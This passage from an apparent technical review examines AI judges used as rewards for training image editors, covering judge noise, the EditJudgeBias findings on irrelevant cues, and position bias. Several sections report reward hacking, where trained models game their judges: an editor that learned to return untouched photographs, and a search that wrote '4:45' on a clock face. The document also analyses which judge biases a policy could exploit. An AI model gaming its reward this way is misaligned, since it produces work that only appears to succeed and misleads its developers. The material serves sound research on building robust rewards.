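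Independent errors don't cancel. If real quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ within the group and the errors have one of $\sigma_e$, the expected advantages shrink by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_q = 0.10$ and $\sigma_e = 0.05$, the factor is 0.89. If the edits in a group are closer in quality and $\sigma_q$ is only 0.02, it drops to 0.37, because most of the variation in scores is then noise. The factor, like the 0.61 in the yes-or-no example, is the correlation between the judge's scores and real quality. Unlike $J$, it can't be negative, so independent errors added to a score can't reverse the direction of learning.

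One advantage of the yes-or-no verdict is that an error of 0.05 changes it only for edits close to the pass mark, whereas the same error always changes a graded score.

In a checklist, errors on separate criteria partly average out, but small differences between outputs remain hard to detect. Annotators agreed with 94.8% of the marks in RubricRL. If the judge gets the other 5.2% wrong, independently and equally often in both directions, a picture that meets one more of the ten criteria than another will earn a higher reward 69% of the time and a lower one 7% of the time. The two will tie in the remaining cases.

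### Asking the judge more than once

A developer can reduce independent errors by asking for several verdicts and taking the majority. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104.$$

If both error rates are 0.20 and the errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts raises $J$ from 0.60 to 0.79. If the three verdicts always err together, the error rate stays at 0.20 and the extra queries don't help. It is more realistic to assume that the verdicts share some of their errors. If shared errors account for half of the 0.20, three verdicts reduce the error rate to about 0.13, and no number of verdicts can bring it below 0.10.

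For averages, the usual measure is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. Four votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of language models is worth, mainly on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. The panel never beat its best member, and when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

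Other panels of judges show similar losses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each individual judge, which suggests that even the equivalent of two or three independent votes can help.

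These experiments measured accuracy on fixed items, most of them text. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested methods for combining correlated judges inside reinforcement learning.

Even when errors are independent, judging the same picture repeatedly may not be the best use of compute. When half the outputs are good and both error rates are 0.20, a single verdict has a squared correlation with real quality of 0.36, and a majority vote of three raises it to 0.63. Judging one picture three times therefore gives about 1.7 times as much signal as judging it once, while judging three different pictures once each gives three times as much. Repeated judging makes sense mainly when generating a picture takes much more compute than judging it.

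### What the error model leaves out

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can change. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that robustness studies usually make this assumption. It describes arithmetic experiments in which random false positives only held learning back, while systematic ones could make it collapse. If a visible feature of an edit sways the judge, the policy can produce that feature more often, and the error rates measured before training no longer apply.

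Cai and colleagues tested a version of this problem. They set the false-positive rate at 0.20 and the false-negative rate at 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. $J$ was positive for both, at 0.75 and 0.35, yet uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9. But Gupta and Joshi report that the correction, even with the true error rates, didn't help when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes.

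Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in one run each. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the real score fell, which purely random errors would not explain.

Error rates also depend on what the judge has to look at. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that use screenshots to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In one of its tests, 88% of the errors were false positives, and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps. Rewording the judge's instruction can reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), optimising the instruction for a judge of robot videos cut its false-positive rate from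 26.1% to zero, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

It is hard to find studies that measure the error rates of a judge of image edits and trace their effect on the editor it trains. *Visual Jev Rewards* measures the judge's accuracy with $J$, which is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Fine-tuning the judge raised $J$ from 0.68 to 0.90 for single questions. But the training experiment compared the fine-tuned judge with direct grades from a larger model, so it doesn't show how much the higher $J$ improved the editor.

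## Which irrelevant features sway judges of edits

A *judge bias* is a consistent shift in verdicts that comes from something unrelated to quality. Random errors mostly slow training down, whereas biased errors all push the policy in one direction. If a judge gives higher scores to pictures with stronger colours, the policy may get more reward by strengthening colours than by painting cars better.

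Such biases are hard to measure in pictures because a change meant to be irrelevant can affect the quality of an edit. Brightening the picture, for example, might hide a flaw or spoil the shade of red that the instruction asked for, which would justify a different score. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem with EditJudgeBias, a benchmark that makes changes meant to leave quality unaffected and then checks that they did.

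### Thirteen cues and five judges

EditJudgeBias contains 1,196 edits from five existing collections. The judge sees each edit with and without a *cue*, such as a sticker in the corner. Ten cues alter the edited picture, two add a sentence to the judge's prompt, and one swaps the order in which the judge sees two edits.

The five judges are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, an older set of scoring instructions used here with GPT-4o. Each judge gives an edit three scores from 1 to 10, for following the instruction, the quality of the edit and preserving detail, so the total ranges from 3 to 30. In a separate test, the judge chooses between two edits of the same photograph.

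The researchers showed three AI models each edit with and without the picture cue, and asked whether the cue had changed the edit's quality or meaning. People also checked 30 examples of each cue. Only one cue, a magnified copy of the edited area placed in a corner, clearly raised doubts. People said it had changed the edit at least slightly in 11 of the 30 examples, so the researchers left it out of their totals.

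These checks have weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three checking models, detected only about 3% of edits that the researchers had completely undone. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected most of them, but it is also one of the five judges.

The human checkers were told that if the task was to remove a car and the car is still gone, the edit hasn't changed, even if overlays cover the picture. But the judges also rate how well the edit preserves detail, and an unrequested sticker breaks the instruction to "leave the rest alone". Some of the lower scores may therefore be legitimate, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. This objection doesn't apply to the sentences in the prompt, which don't change the picture.

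### Separating bias from noise

A judge can give different scores to the same edit even with random sampling turned off. If the researchers compared every shift with zero, they would mistake this variation for bias, so they measured it in two ways. For the no-change control, they saved the picture again as a high-quality JPEG, which alters the file but nothing visible. For the other baseline, they repeated exactly the same question for 200 edits.

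The baselines catch different kinds of noise, and either can be the larger. Repeating the question moved GPT-5.5's ratings more than the control did, while the reverse was true for Gemini. A shift counts only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval lies above both noise floors. (Each floor is the 20th percentile of 2,000 resampled estimates, so it lies slightly below the best estimate of the noise.)

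For example, the sticker changed Kimi's rating for following the instruction by an average of 1.05 points, well above its floors of 0.27 and 0.20. It changed Gemini's by 1.48 points, which doesn't count because Gemini's higher floor was 1.75.

This test ignores the direction of a shift. The researchers also averaged the signed shifts, so that random increases and decreases cancel out. A noisy judge can fail the noise test and still shift consistently in one direction, as Gemini did with the sticker.

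### What moved the scores

The table adds up the average shifts in the three ratings and gives the lowest and highest result among the five judges.

| Cue | What changes | Shift in the total score | Could an editor produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | The prompt says earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly | +0.9 to +1.6 | No |
| Model name | The prompt names the model that made the edit | −0.2 to +0.5 | No |
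| Caption | A white bar repeats the instruction after the word "Edited" | −0.3 to +0.7 | Yes |
| Saturation | Colours are 20% stronger | −0.2 to +0.1 | Yes |
| Filter | More contrast, warmer colours, sharper edges | −0.3 to 0.0 | Yes |
| Watermark | The words "Reference Image" in a corner | −0.9 to +0.1 | Yes |
| Brightness | The picture is 20% brighter | −0.6 to −0.3 | Yes |
| Border | A black frame around the picture | −1.8 to −0.4 | Yes |
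| Red box | A rectangle around the edited area | −2.2 to −0.3 | Yes |
| Text | A word from the instruction along the top edge | −2.7 to −0.9 | Yes |
| Sticker | An unrelated object covers at most 4% of the picture | −3.7 to −1.9 | Yes |

The claimed majority raised all three ratings from all five judges, although it contained no information about the edit. This is the clearest evidence of bias in the study. The sticker had the largest effect, moving every rating by every judge more than brightness, saturation, the filter, the border, the watermark or the text did. The effect of added saturation never exceeded both noise floors.

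Each rating has 55 results, one for each combination of the 11 cues and five judges. For following the instruction, about half of the results exceeded both floors, compared with 34 of the 55 for the quality of the edit and 32 for preserving detail.

Brightening the pictures slightly lowered the scores that all five judges gave. This may be because some instructions were about light or colour, so brightening undid or exaggerated the edit. But with those cases excluded, four of the five judges still gave brighter pictures significantly lower scores.

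A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, which OmniDiagram uses to reward diagrams, gave similar results. The claimed majority raised the total score it gave by 1.3 points, and the sticker lowered it by 2.4.

Putting the five judges' scores on a common scale and taking the median didn't solve the problem either. The median still rose with the claimed majority and fell with the sticker. It cancelled only the effects of the caption and the model name, which raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

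According to Huang and colleagues, FRAME (Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of judges of pictures generated from text, found that eight visual manipulations could inflate scores but didn't verify that they were harmless. In EditJudgeBias, changes to the picture mostly lowered scores. One explanation is that a judge of edits is also given the source photograph, so a text band or border shows up as something the editor added without being asked. In a picture generated from text, it might pass as part of the design.

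### When a shift changes the ranking

A penalty that applies equally to every edit doesn't change how the edits rank. The researchers tested this by comparing judges' scores with human ratings. Agreement didn't change significantly in 131 of 165 comparisons. Of the 34 significant changes, 33 were decreases.

The text band, red box, brightness and border were the only cues tested against both sets of human ratings. The text band lowered scores sharply but reduced their rank correlation with people's ratings by only 0.03 on average. The red box reduced it by 0.09. After a correction for picking out the most extreme result, only the red box, of the four, had a significant effect.

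Rankings change more when only some pictures contain the cue. On one benchmark, with 17 editors, the researchers added the text band to one editor's pictures at a time. This moved that editor 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, depending on the judge. With each of the five judges, it could also change which editor came first. On the other benchmark, with eight editors, the average move was less than one place and the leader never changed.

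When only some outputs in a rollout group have black borders, the penalty for the border lowers those outputs' advantages. If every output has one, subtracting the group's mean removes the penalty.

### Choices between two edits

A judge that compares two edits can favour the one it sees first, which can't happen when it scores edits one at a time. In a test on 616 pairs, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, while repeating the question without a swap reversed 10.5%. Random choices would reverse about half the time in both cases, so this judge evidently relied heavily on position. Its choices matched human preferences only 49.9% of the time.

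Wu and colleagues found a milder effect in the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which picked the better edit 55.3% of the time when that edit was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right.

A common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and keep only the choices that agree. For GPT-5.5, this raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.0% but kept only 81% of the pairs. For Qwen3.5-Plus, it kept 31% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with people on only 37% of those. Asking twice therefore helps a judge with a moderate position bias, but it can't fix one whose choices depend on little besides position.

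Telling judges that most people preferred one edit also had a strong effect on their choices. When the prompt said that 90% of human evaluators preferred the edit that people had actually rejected, accuracy fell by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the judge. When the claim favoured the edit people preferred, accuracy rose by 4 to 26 points. In scoring, a vaguer version of the claim added less than two points to a total out of 30, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A small shift in a judge's opinion can also be enough to change which of two edits it chooses when it rates them about equally.

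The other cues mostly affected choices in the same way as they affected scores. The sticker and the text band tended to make an edit lose, while saturation, the filter and the watermark made little difference.

### Is a stable judge stable in every way?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable judge when the order changed, keeping its choice in about 90% of pairs, but its scores shifted the most on average. Huang and colleagues conclude from such reversals in rank that robustness has several distinct parts, which can't be seen in a single figure.

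However, their ranking for scoring doesn't subtract each judge's own noise. The table compares the average change in a rating with the higher of the judge's two noise floors.

| Judge | Average change with a cue | Noise floor | Change divided by floor | Rank for stability when the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.29 | 1.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 2 |
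| VIEScore | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 5 |

When the cues' effects are measured relative to noise, the judges rank in almost the same order as they do for stability under swaps. Gemini's last place in scoring therefore reflects its noise more than its sensitivity to the cues. That noise also seems to have varied during the experiment, since the no-change control moved Gemini's instruction-following rating by about 1.75 points, while added saturation moved it by only 0.82.

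Dividing by the floor makes noisy judges look better than they are, though, because noise can hide a real bias. With the sticker, Gemini's total score fell by 3.6 points, about as much as GPT-5.5's. Used as a reward, such a judge would be both noisy and biased.

### What this means for yes-or-no verdicts

EditJudgeBias doesn't test judges that pass or fail an edit. In theory, a bias should change fewer of their verdicts than it would graded scores, but reverse each verdict it changes. Suppose a judge's total scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 20. A shift of −0.5, similar to the effect of brightness, would change 4% of the verdicts. A shift of −3, similar to the effect of the sticker, would change 23%. Either shift would change every graded score.

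The harmlessness checks offer some indirect evidence, because the checking models answered yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash found no change in 98% of the edits with a sticker, close to its 99.6% for the no-change control. As a judge, the same model took 3.6 points off for the sticker. However, for the check, Gemini saw both versions side by side and answered a narrow question about what the cue had changed. The result fits the earlier evidence that specific questions help, but it doesn't show that answers to a general question such as "Did the edit succeed?" would be unaffected by the sticker.

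A judge's answers can also be stable because it misses errors. GPT-4o-mini rarely flagged the cues, but it also rarely flagged undone edits. Suggestion can sway yes-or-no answers too, as the scissors example in *AlphaGRPO* showed.

### Faults that developers found in their own judges

EditJudgeBias tests general-purpose models, but many developers train a specialised judge. Wu and colleagues report two recurring faults in EditReward, which they trained on human grades. It tends to overrate pictures with bright, saturated colours. In one example, it gave an over-saturated picture 3.8 out of 4, while experts gave it about 2. It also sometimes misses damage outside the edited area. One edit changed the right object but badly distorted the background, and still got 3.5. The paper gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how common these faults are.

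The preference for strong colours seems to conflict with EditJudgeBias, which found that saturation had no effect beyond noise. But EditJudgeBias didn't test EditReward, and it increased saturation by only 20%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the model they started with. The human grades for visual quality might also have contributed, since they covered how appealing a picture looked as well as its realism.

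Judges missing background changes is a wider problem. On the benchmark that Luo and colleagues built for EditScore, experts ranked edits separately for following the instruction and for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Judges agreed with the experts less often on the second ranking.

| Judge | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% |
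| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 72.2% | 72.0% |

Luo and colleagues say the gap arises because judging preservation requires comparing two pictures closely. People also find this hard. Experts working alone all gave the same ranking for preservation in 82.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for pairs who discussed what they saw. Special training and averaging can evidently help a judge with this task, since EditScore-7B did equally well on both qualities.

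### Inflated scores and a way to check them

Judges can also be too generous. In *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied edits that place an object from one photograph into a scene from another. When the judge rated every aspect of an edit at once, its scores averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the edit put a watch on a runner's wrist with the dial turned sideways, so the runner couldn't read it. Several scoring methods still gave the edit between 4.4 and 5 out of 5, and the judge praised the lighting in its explanations.

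Scoring does harm when flawed and flawless edits get the same score at the top of the scale. A high average alone is harmless, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The 0.95 average had a variance of 0.029. The largest variance possible with that mean is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, so most edits must have scored close to 1 and a few far lower, which made this graded score close to a lenient yes-or-no verdict in practice.

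The remedy, called Evaluation-Verification Reward (EVR), rates five aspects separately: the inserted object, the scene, how well they fit together, the instruction and the image quality. For each aspect, the judge writes five short evaluations, each with a reason and a score $S_i$ from 1 to 5. A second request, which can go to the same model, checks each reason against the pictures and accepts it ($v_i = 1$) or rejects it ($v_i = 0$). The score for the aspect is the average of the accepted ones:

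$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i}$$

Suppose the five evaluations of how the watch fits the wrist give it 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3, which average 4.4. If only the evaluation that mentions the sideways face passes the check, the score is 3. The final reward is the geometric mean of the scores for the five aspects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| How the judge scores | Average | Variance | Agreement with people |
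|---|---|---|---|
| All aspects at once | 0.95 | 0.029 | 0.473 |
| Each aspect, printed score | 0.79 | 0.043 | 0.578 |
| Each aspect, printed score after reasoning | 0.79 | 0.074 | 0.629 |
| Each aspect, expected score | 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.643 |
| Each aspect, average of five reasoned scores | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.659 |
| Each aspect, five reasoned scores with the check | 0.63 | 0.073 | 0.707 |

(The paper uses different names for the methods in its two sets of results, which the table matches by their descriptions.)

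Rating the aspects separately improved agreement with people the most, and the check then added about 0.05 over plain averaging. These agreement figures are better evidence for the check than the variance is, because single reasoned scores had almost exactly the same variance as the checked ones but agreed with people less. Miao and colleagues, however, take the lower average and greater variance as proof of a more trustworthy reward.

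The check's wording may cause part of the drop to 0.63. Its instructions say that criticism about physical laws or the way an object is worn "may not be groundless", which encourages the model to keep the harshest evaluations.

The experiment also shows why averaging isn't enough. A single evaluation contained a valid claim in 70% of cases, and at least one of five did in 89%. If the evaluations had failed independently, the second figure would have been 99.8%. The judge tended to repeat the same mistake, and the check can't select a correct evaluation when there isn't one.

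Checking the scores affected their agreement with people more than it affected the trained editor. The team trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with DiffusionNFT, and a stronger model graded the results. Training with unchecked scores raised the editor's overall score from 0.56 to 0.66, and training with checked scores raised it to 0.68.

### Which biases a policy could exploit

A policy can exploit a bias only if it can produce the feature that raises the reward, and produce it more in some outputs than in others. The claimed majority raises scores, but the editing model can't exploit it, because the developer writes the judge's prompt and the prompt is the same for every edit in a group. The software decides which of two edits the judge sees first, so a position bias adds errors to rewards based on comparisons, such as the win rates in Pref-GRPO, but the model can't exploit it either.

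An editing model can add text, borders and stickers, but the judges in EditJudgeBias mostly gave lower scores to images with these additions, so training on their scores would discourage them. Captions may be an exception. Printing the instruction on the picture raised VIEScore's rating for instruction-following by 0.39 points and Gemini's by 0.19, and a model that can write legible text could do the same. It could in principle also write on the picture that most reviewers praised the edit, though EditJudgeBias tested that false claim only in the prompt.

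Brightening an image might also raise its score in some cases. Among the third of edits that people rated highest, it raised Gemini's total score by 2.7 points, although it lowered the score overall. That increase may partly reflect noise in Gemini's scores, since the other four judges still gave brighter pictures lower scores.

The faults in EditReward are easier to exploit. An editor fully controls colour, and its outputs for one instruction naturally vary in saturation. When the judge misses background damage, it doesn't reward the damage but fails to penalise it, so an editor that makes bold changes can receive the full reward for following the instruction while ruining the rest of the photograph.

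A judge's slight preference for an irrelevant feature can matter when a group's edits are otherwise equal, because GRPO magnifies small differences in score. If one of four equally good edits scores 0.01 higher than the others because its colours are stronger, it gets the same advantage as if it had succeeded and the other three had failed.

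## What the policy learns to exploit

A judge that scores strongly coloured pictures 0.02 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, can still evaluate finished edits well. It is riskier as a source of rewards, because the policy controls the colours and small shifts towards stronger colour can add up over many training steps.

Suppose 5% of an editor's pictures have such colours, which don't affect their real quality. If real quality varies within a group by a standard deviation of 0.10, the judge's bonus is worth 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose also that each training step multiplies an output's probability by $e^{0.1A}$, where $A$ is its advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each step then multiplies the odds of a strongly coloured picture by $e^{0.1 \times 0.2}$, an increase of about 2%.

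| Training steps | Pictures with strong colours | Contribution of the bonus to the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 150 | 51% | 0.010 |
| 300 | 96% | 0.019 |

After 300 steps, nearly every picture has the fault, but the fault has raised the average reward by less than 0.02, which a developer would hardly notice. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.02, the odds of a picture having the fault grow by about 10% a step instead.

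Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the longer-term result for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model in place of human opinion, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

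$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond it makes the policy worse. Larger imitations allowed more improvement before the decline. Work on image models since then has added cases in which the pictures themselves show how the policy earned its reward.

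### The editor that stopped editing

The clearest case is *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with DiffusionNFT. Its judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, is Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on about 370,000 graded edits. To produce the grades, one model listed the differences between the source image and the edit, and another used that list to grade the edit. The researchers had noticed that models describe differences better than they grade edits directly.

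The judge gives two grades from 1 to 5, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. *Execution* ($E$) measures whether the edit carries out the instruction, and *consistency* ($C$) measures whether it leaves everything else alone. The first reward was a plain average:

$$R = 0.5\,E + 0.5\,C$$

The editor learned to return pictures almost identical to the source. Raising the weight of execution to 0.6 reduced the problem without removing it. The researchers then switched to a formula they call Consistency-Modulated Execution (CME):

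$$R = E\,(0.6 + 0.4\,C)$$

The next table applies the three formulas to invented grades for the red car.

| Output | $E$ | $C$ | Equal weights | 0.6 for execution | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half-painted car, other damage | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Red car, pink door | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Different picture of a red car | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

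If the reward is a sum of the two grades, an extra 0.1 of consistency adds the same amount whether or not the editor has changed anything. Under CME it adds $0.04E$, which is zero for an untouched photograph. CME protects less against the opposite fault, since an editor that replaces the whole picture can still score 0.60, while a plain product of the two grades would give that picture 0.

Zhao and colleagues compared the formulas on GEdit-Bench, where semantic consistency covers both following the instruction and preserving the rest.

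| Reward in training | Semantic consistency | Picture quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 for execution | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| CME | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, picture quality reached its highest value while the editor almost stopped following instructions. This is typical of copying the input, because an unedited photograph has no editing flaws.

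The paper calls this reward hacking, but its account is incomplete. Copying scores only about 0.50, and the original editor followed instructions well enough that it should have scored higher. The paper also reports that the reward rose steadily only with CME. Training may instead have favoured slightly smaller edits because they gained consistency and lost little in execution. Once all 16 outputs in a group are copies, they all have an execution grade of 0, and none of them can move the policy back towards editing.

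CME may not have completely removed the incentive to make timid edits. It raised picture quality by 0.34 points and semantic consistency by only 0.10, although neither of the judge's grades measures picture quality directly. With the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, semantic consistency fell from 8.15 to 8.04 while the overall score rose from 7.54 to 7.69. Timid edits would produce this pattern, but so would cleaner ones, and the paper doesn't measure how much of each photograph the editors changed.

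The same comparison also tested the reward from *UniWorld-V2*, which is the expected score from a judge with 32 billion parameters. The editor trained on it dropped to 4.06 on GEdit-Bench, whereas *UniWorld-V2* reports 7.76 from the same starting model. Semantic consistency and picture quality both fell sharply, so the editor wasn't simply copying its input. Zhao and colleagues blame noisy scores, but noise doesn't explain why the original experiment succeeded. Zhao and colleagues used different training data and far less of it, and these differences may account for part of the gap.

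A related failure appeared when they trained an image generator only on how well its pictures followed the prompt. If the prompt merely named some objects, the generator tended to draw their black silhouettes. The remedy was again to multiply, this time with $I$ for following the prompt and $Q$ for quality:

$$R = I\,(0.4 + 0.6\,Q)$$

A silhouette that matches the prompt perfectly but has no visual quality now earns 0.4 instead of 1. The paper doesn't compare generators trained with and without this change.

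### Small judges and large ones

*UniWorld-V2* reports the opposite failure. Training the editor with a 3-billion-parameter judge produced edits that strayed from the source photograph, evidently because the judge didn't penalise this enough. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem.

The evidence for hacking is example pictures and curves of the reward and its variance. The paper gives no benchmark score for the editor trained with the smallest judge. It classes the 7-billion-parameter judge as hacked because its reward variance collapsed early, yet the editor trained with that judge improved on GEdit-Bench.

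A collapse in reward variance could mean that the policy has improved or that it is exploiting the judge, because variance has to fall in both cases as the policy approaches the maximum reward. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, variance stayed high, so that judge still gave different scores to different edits. Those scores are useful only if they reflect real differences in the quality of the edits.

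A larger judge doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues measured how far three judges' grades were from people's, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used each judge to train the same editor.

| Judge | Average error | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.90 | 7.65 | 4.28 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.62 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

More accurate judges produced better editors, and here the larger general-purpose judge was slightly less accurate than the smaller one. Both general-purpose judges were worst at grading consistency, with errors of more than one point. Three judges are too few to establish a rule, and the average error also counts constant harshness, which would cancel out in comparisons within a group. Still, the result suggests that size helped in *UniWorld-V2* because it made the judge more accurate at this task.

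### A clock with the time written on it

A yes-or-no question can have its own loophole. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) used a judge to guide a search for better pictures. The search happens during generation, not training, so the generator's parameters don't change. It starts many candidate pictures, steers each one toward a higher reward, and keeps the best.

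The prompt was for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, and the reward was the judge's yes-probability for the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong position, and this image still received a high reward.

The researchers tried two repairs. Writing a longer question that ruled out such tricks worked for a few conditions, but with four or more the search got stuck on poor pictures. They had more success adding up the answers to three questions:

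- Is the hour hand between 4 and 5?
- Is the minute hand at 9?
- Is the second hand at 12?

Digits on the clock face don't answer any of these questions. But a clock that shows ten past four, with its second hand at 12, still earns two-thirds of the reward. Sabour and colleagues report that separate questions were more robust, but they give no figures.

Despite the clock example, one version of the method improved with more search on UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts scored by a different judge. Its score rose from 63.3% with 16 candidates to 74.9% with 256. The decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for text didn't appear within that range. The trick could do more damage in training, because a policy rewarded for written digits would become more likely to write them on its next clock, whereas a search starts afresh for every picture.

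### Which format is easier to exploit?

With a strict yes-or-no reward, a group of edits stops contributing to training once they all pass, because their advantages are zero. A judge's slight bias towards strong colours therefore can't influence training unless it changes a verdict. A graded reward still gives different scores to edits that are all good enough, so the policy can keep gaining from whatever raises the score.

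On the other hand, a strict reward gives full credit to a false positive. Suppose none of eight clocks shows the right time, but the judge passes one that has the time written on it in digits. That clock gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A graded judge might give it 0.6 and the others 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The false positive then gets only +1.63, and the two best genuine attempts get +0.82 each, so training also rewards progress towards the right answer. A strict reward is therefore most vulnerable on instructions the policy can't yet follow, while a graded reward is most vulnerable on instructions it already follows well.

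A policy can still earn more reward by raising the yes-probability from 0.95 to 0.99, whereas a strict verdict gives no further reward once the answer is yes. The clock search used the yes-probability, so it shows a loophole in the question rather than a weakness of strict verdicts. The filter in *UniWorld-V2* gives a graded reward something like a stopping point, because it discards groups whose scores are uniformly high.

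The editing model that stopped editing isn't evidence against graded rewards either. If the judge had answered only yes or no on execution and consistency, an untouched photograph would have failed the first and passed the second, still earning 0.50 under equal weights. An untouched image can likewise pass much of a checklist. A checklist limits how much a policy can gain by fooling the judge on one question, but the policy can still earn points on the easy questions and ignore the hard ones.

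In theory, rounding a graded score combines the advantages of yes-or-no and graded rewards. *AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train LlamaGen, which generates images token by token. The reward adds up several scores. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2 predicts human preferences, MANIQA rates visual quality, and the multimodal judge Qwen2.5-VL-3B assesses realism. To limit hacking of CLIP and HPSv2, the researchers mapped each of these two scores to one of three levels: 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

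However, they added the rounded scores to the original scores instead of using the rounded scores alone. If every picture in a group falls into the same level, rounding adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean, so the policy is still rewarded for every small gain in the original score. Near a cutoff, the incentive to make small gains is even stronger. If two pictures score 1.24 and 1.26 and a cutoff lies between them, the difference in reward grows from 0.02 to 0.52.

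With rounding, the total reward kept rising while the model's performance declined late in training, which Yuan and colleagues describe as significant reward hacking. They therefore evaluated earlier versions of the model, after 100 steps for images generated from a category name and 300 for those generated from a text prompt. They don't report a run without rounding.

Their judge also gave yes-or-no answers on whether the picture was AI-generated and whether it had strange features. A "yes" to the first question earned 0. Every picture from the policy is AI-generated, so the policy could earn this reward only when the judge made a mistake. The reward stayed roughly level, which suggests that the policy didn't learn to cause more of these mistakes. The reward for having no strange features rose clearly, but nobody checked whether the pictures had fewer of them.

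### How well the defences work

The same experiment provides better evidence for using a second judge. Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained with the full reward to one trained without the multimodal judge. GenEval checks the pictures with an object detector, while HPSv2 and ImageReward are models that predict human preferences. The researchers calculated the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores on DrawBench, a set of test prompts.

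| Reward in training | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.153 | −1.784 | 0.306 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and MANIQA | 0.209 | −0.683 | 0.260 |
| The same with the multimodal judge | 0.208 | −0.712 | 0.324 |

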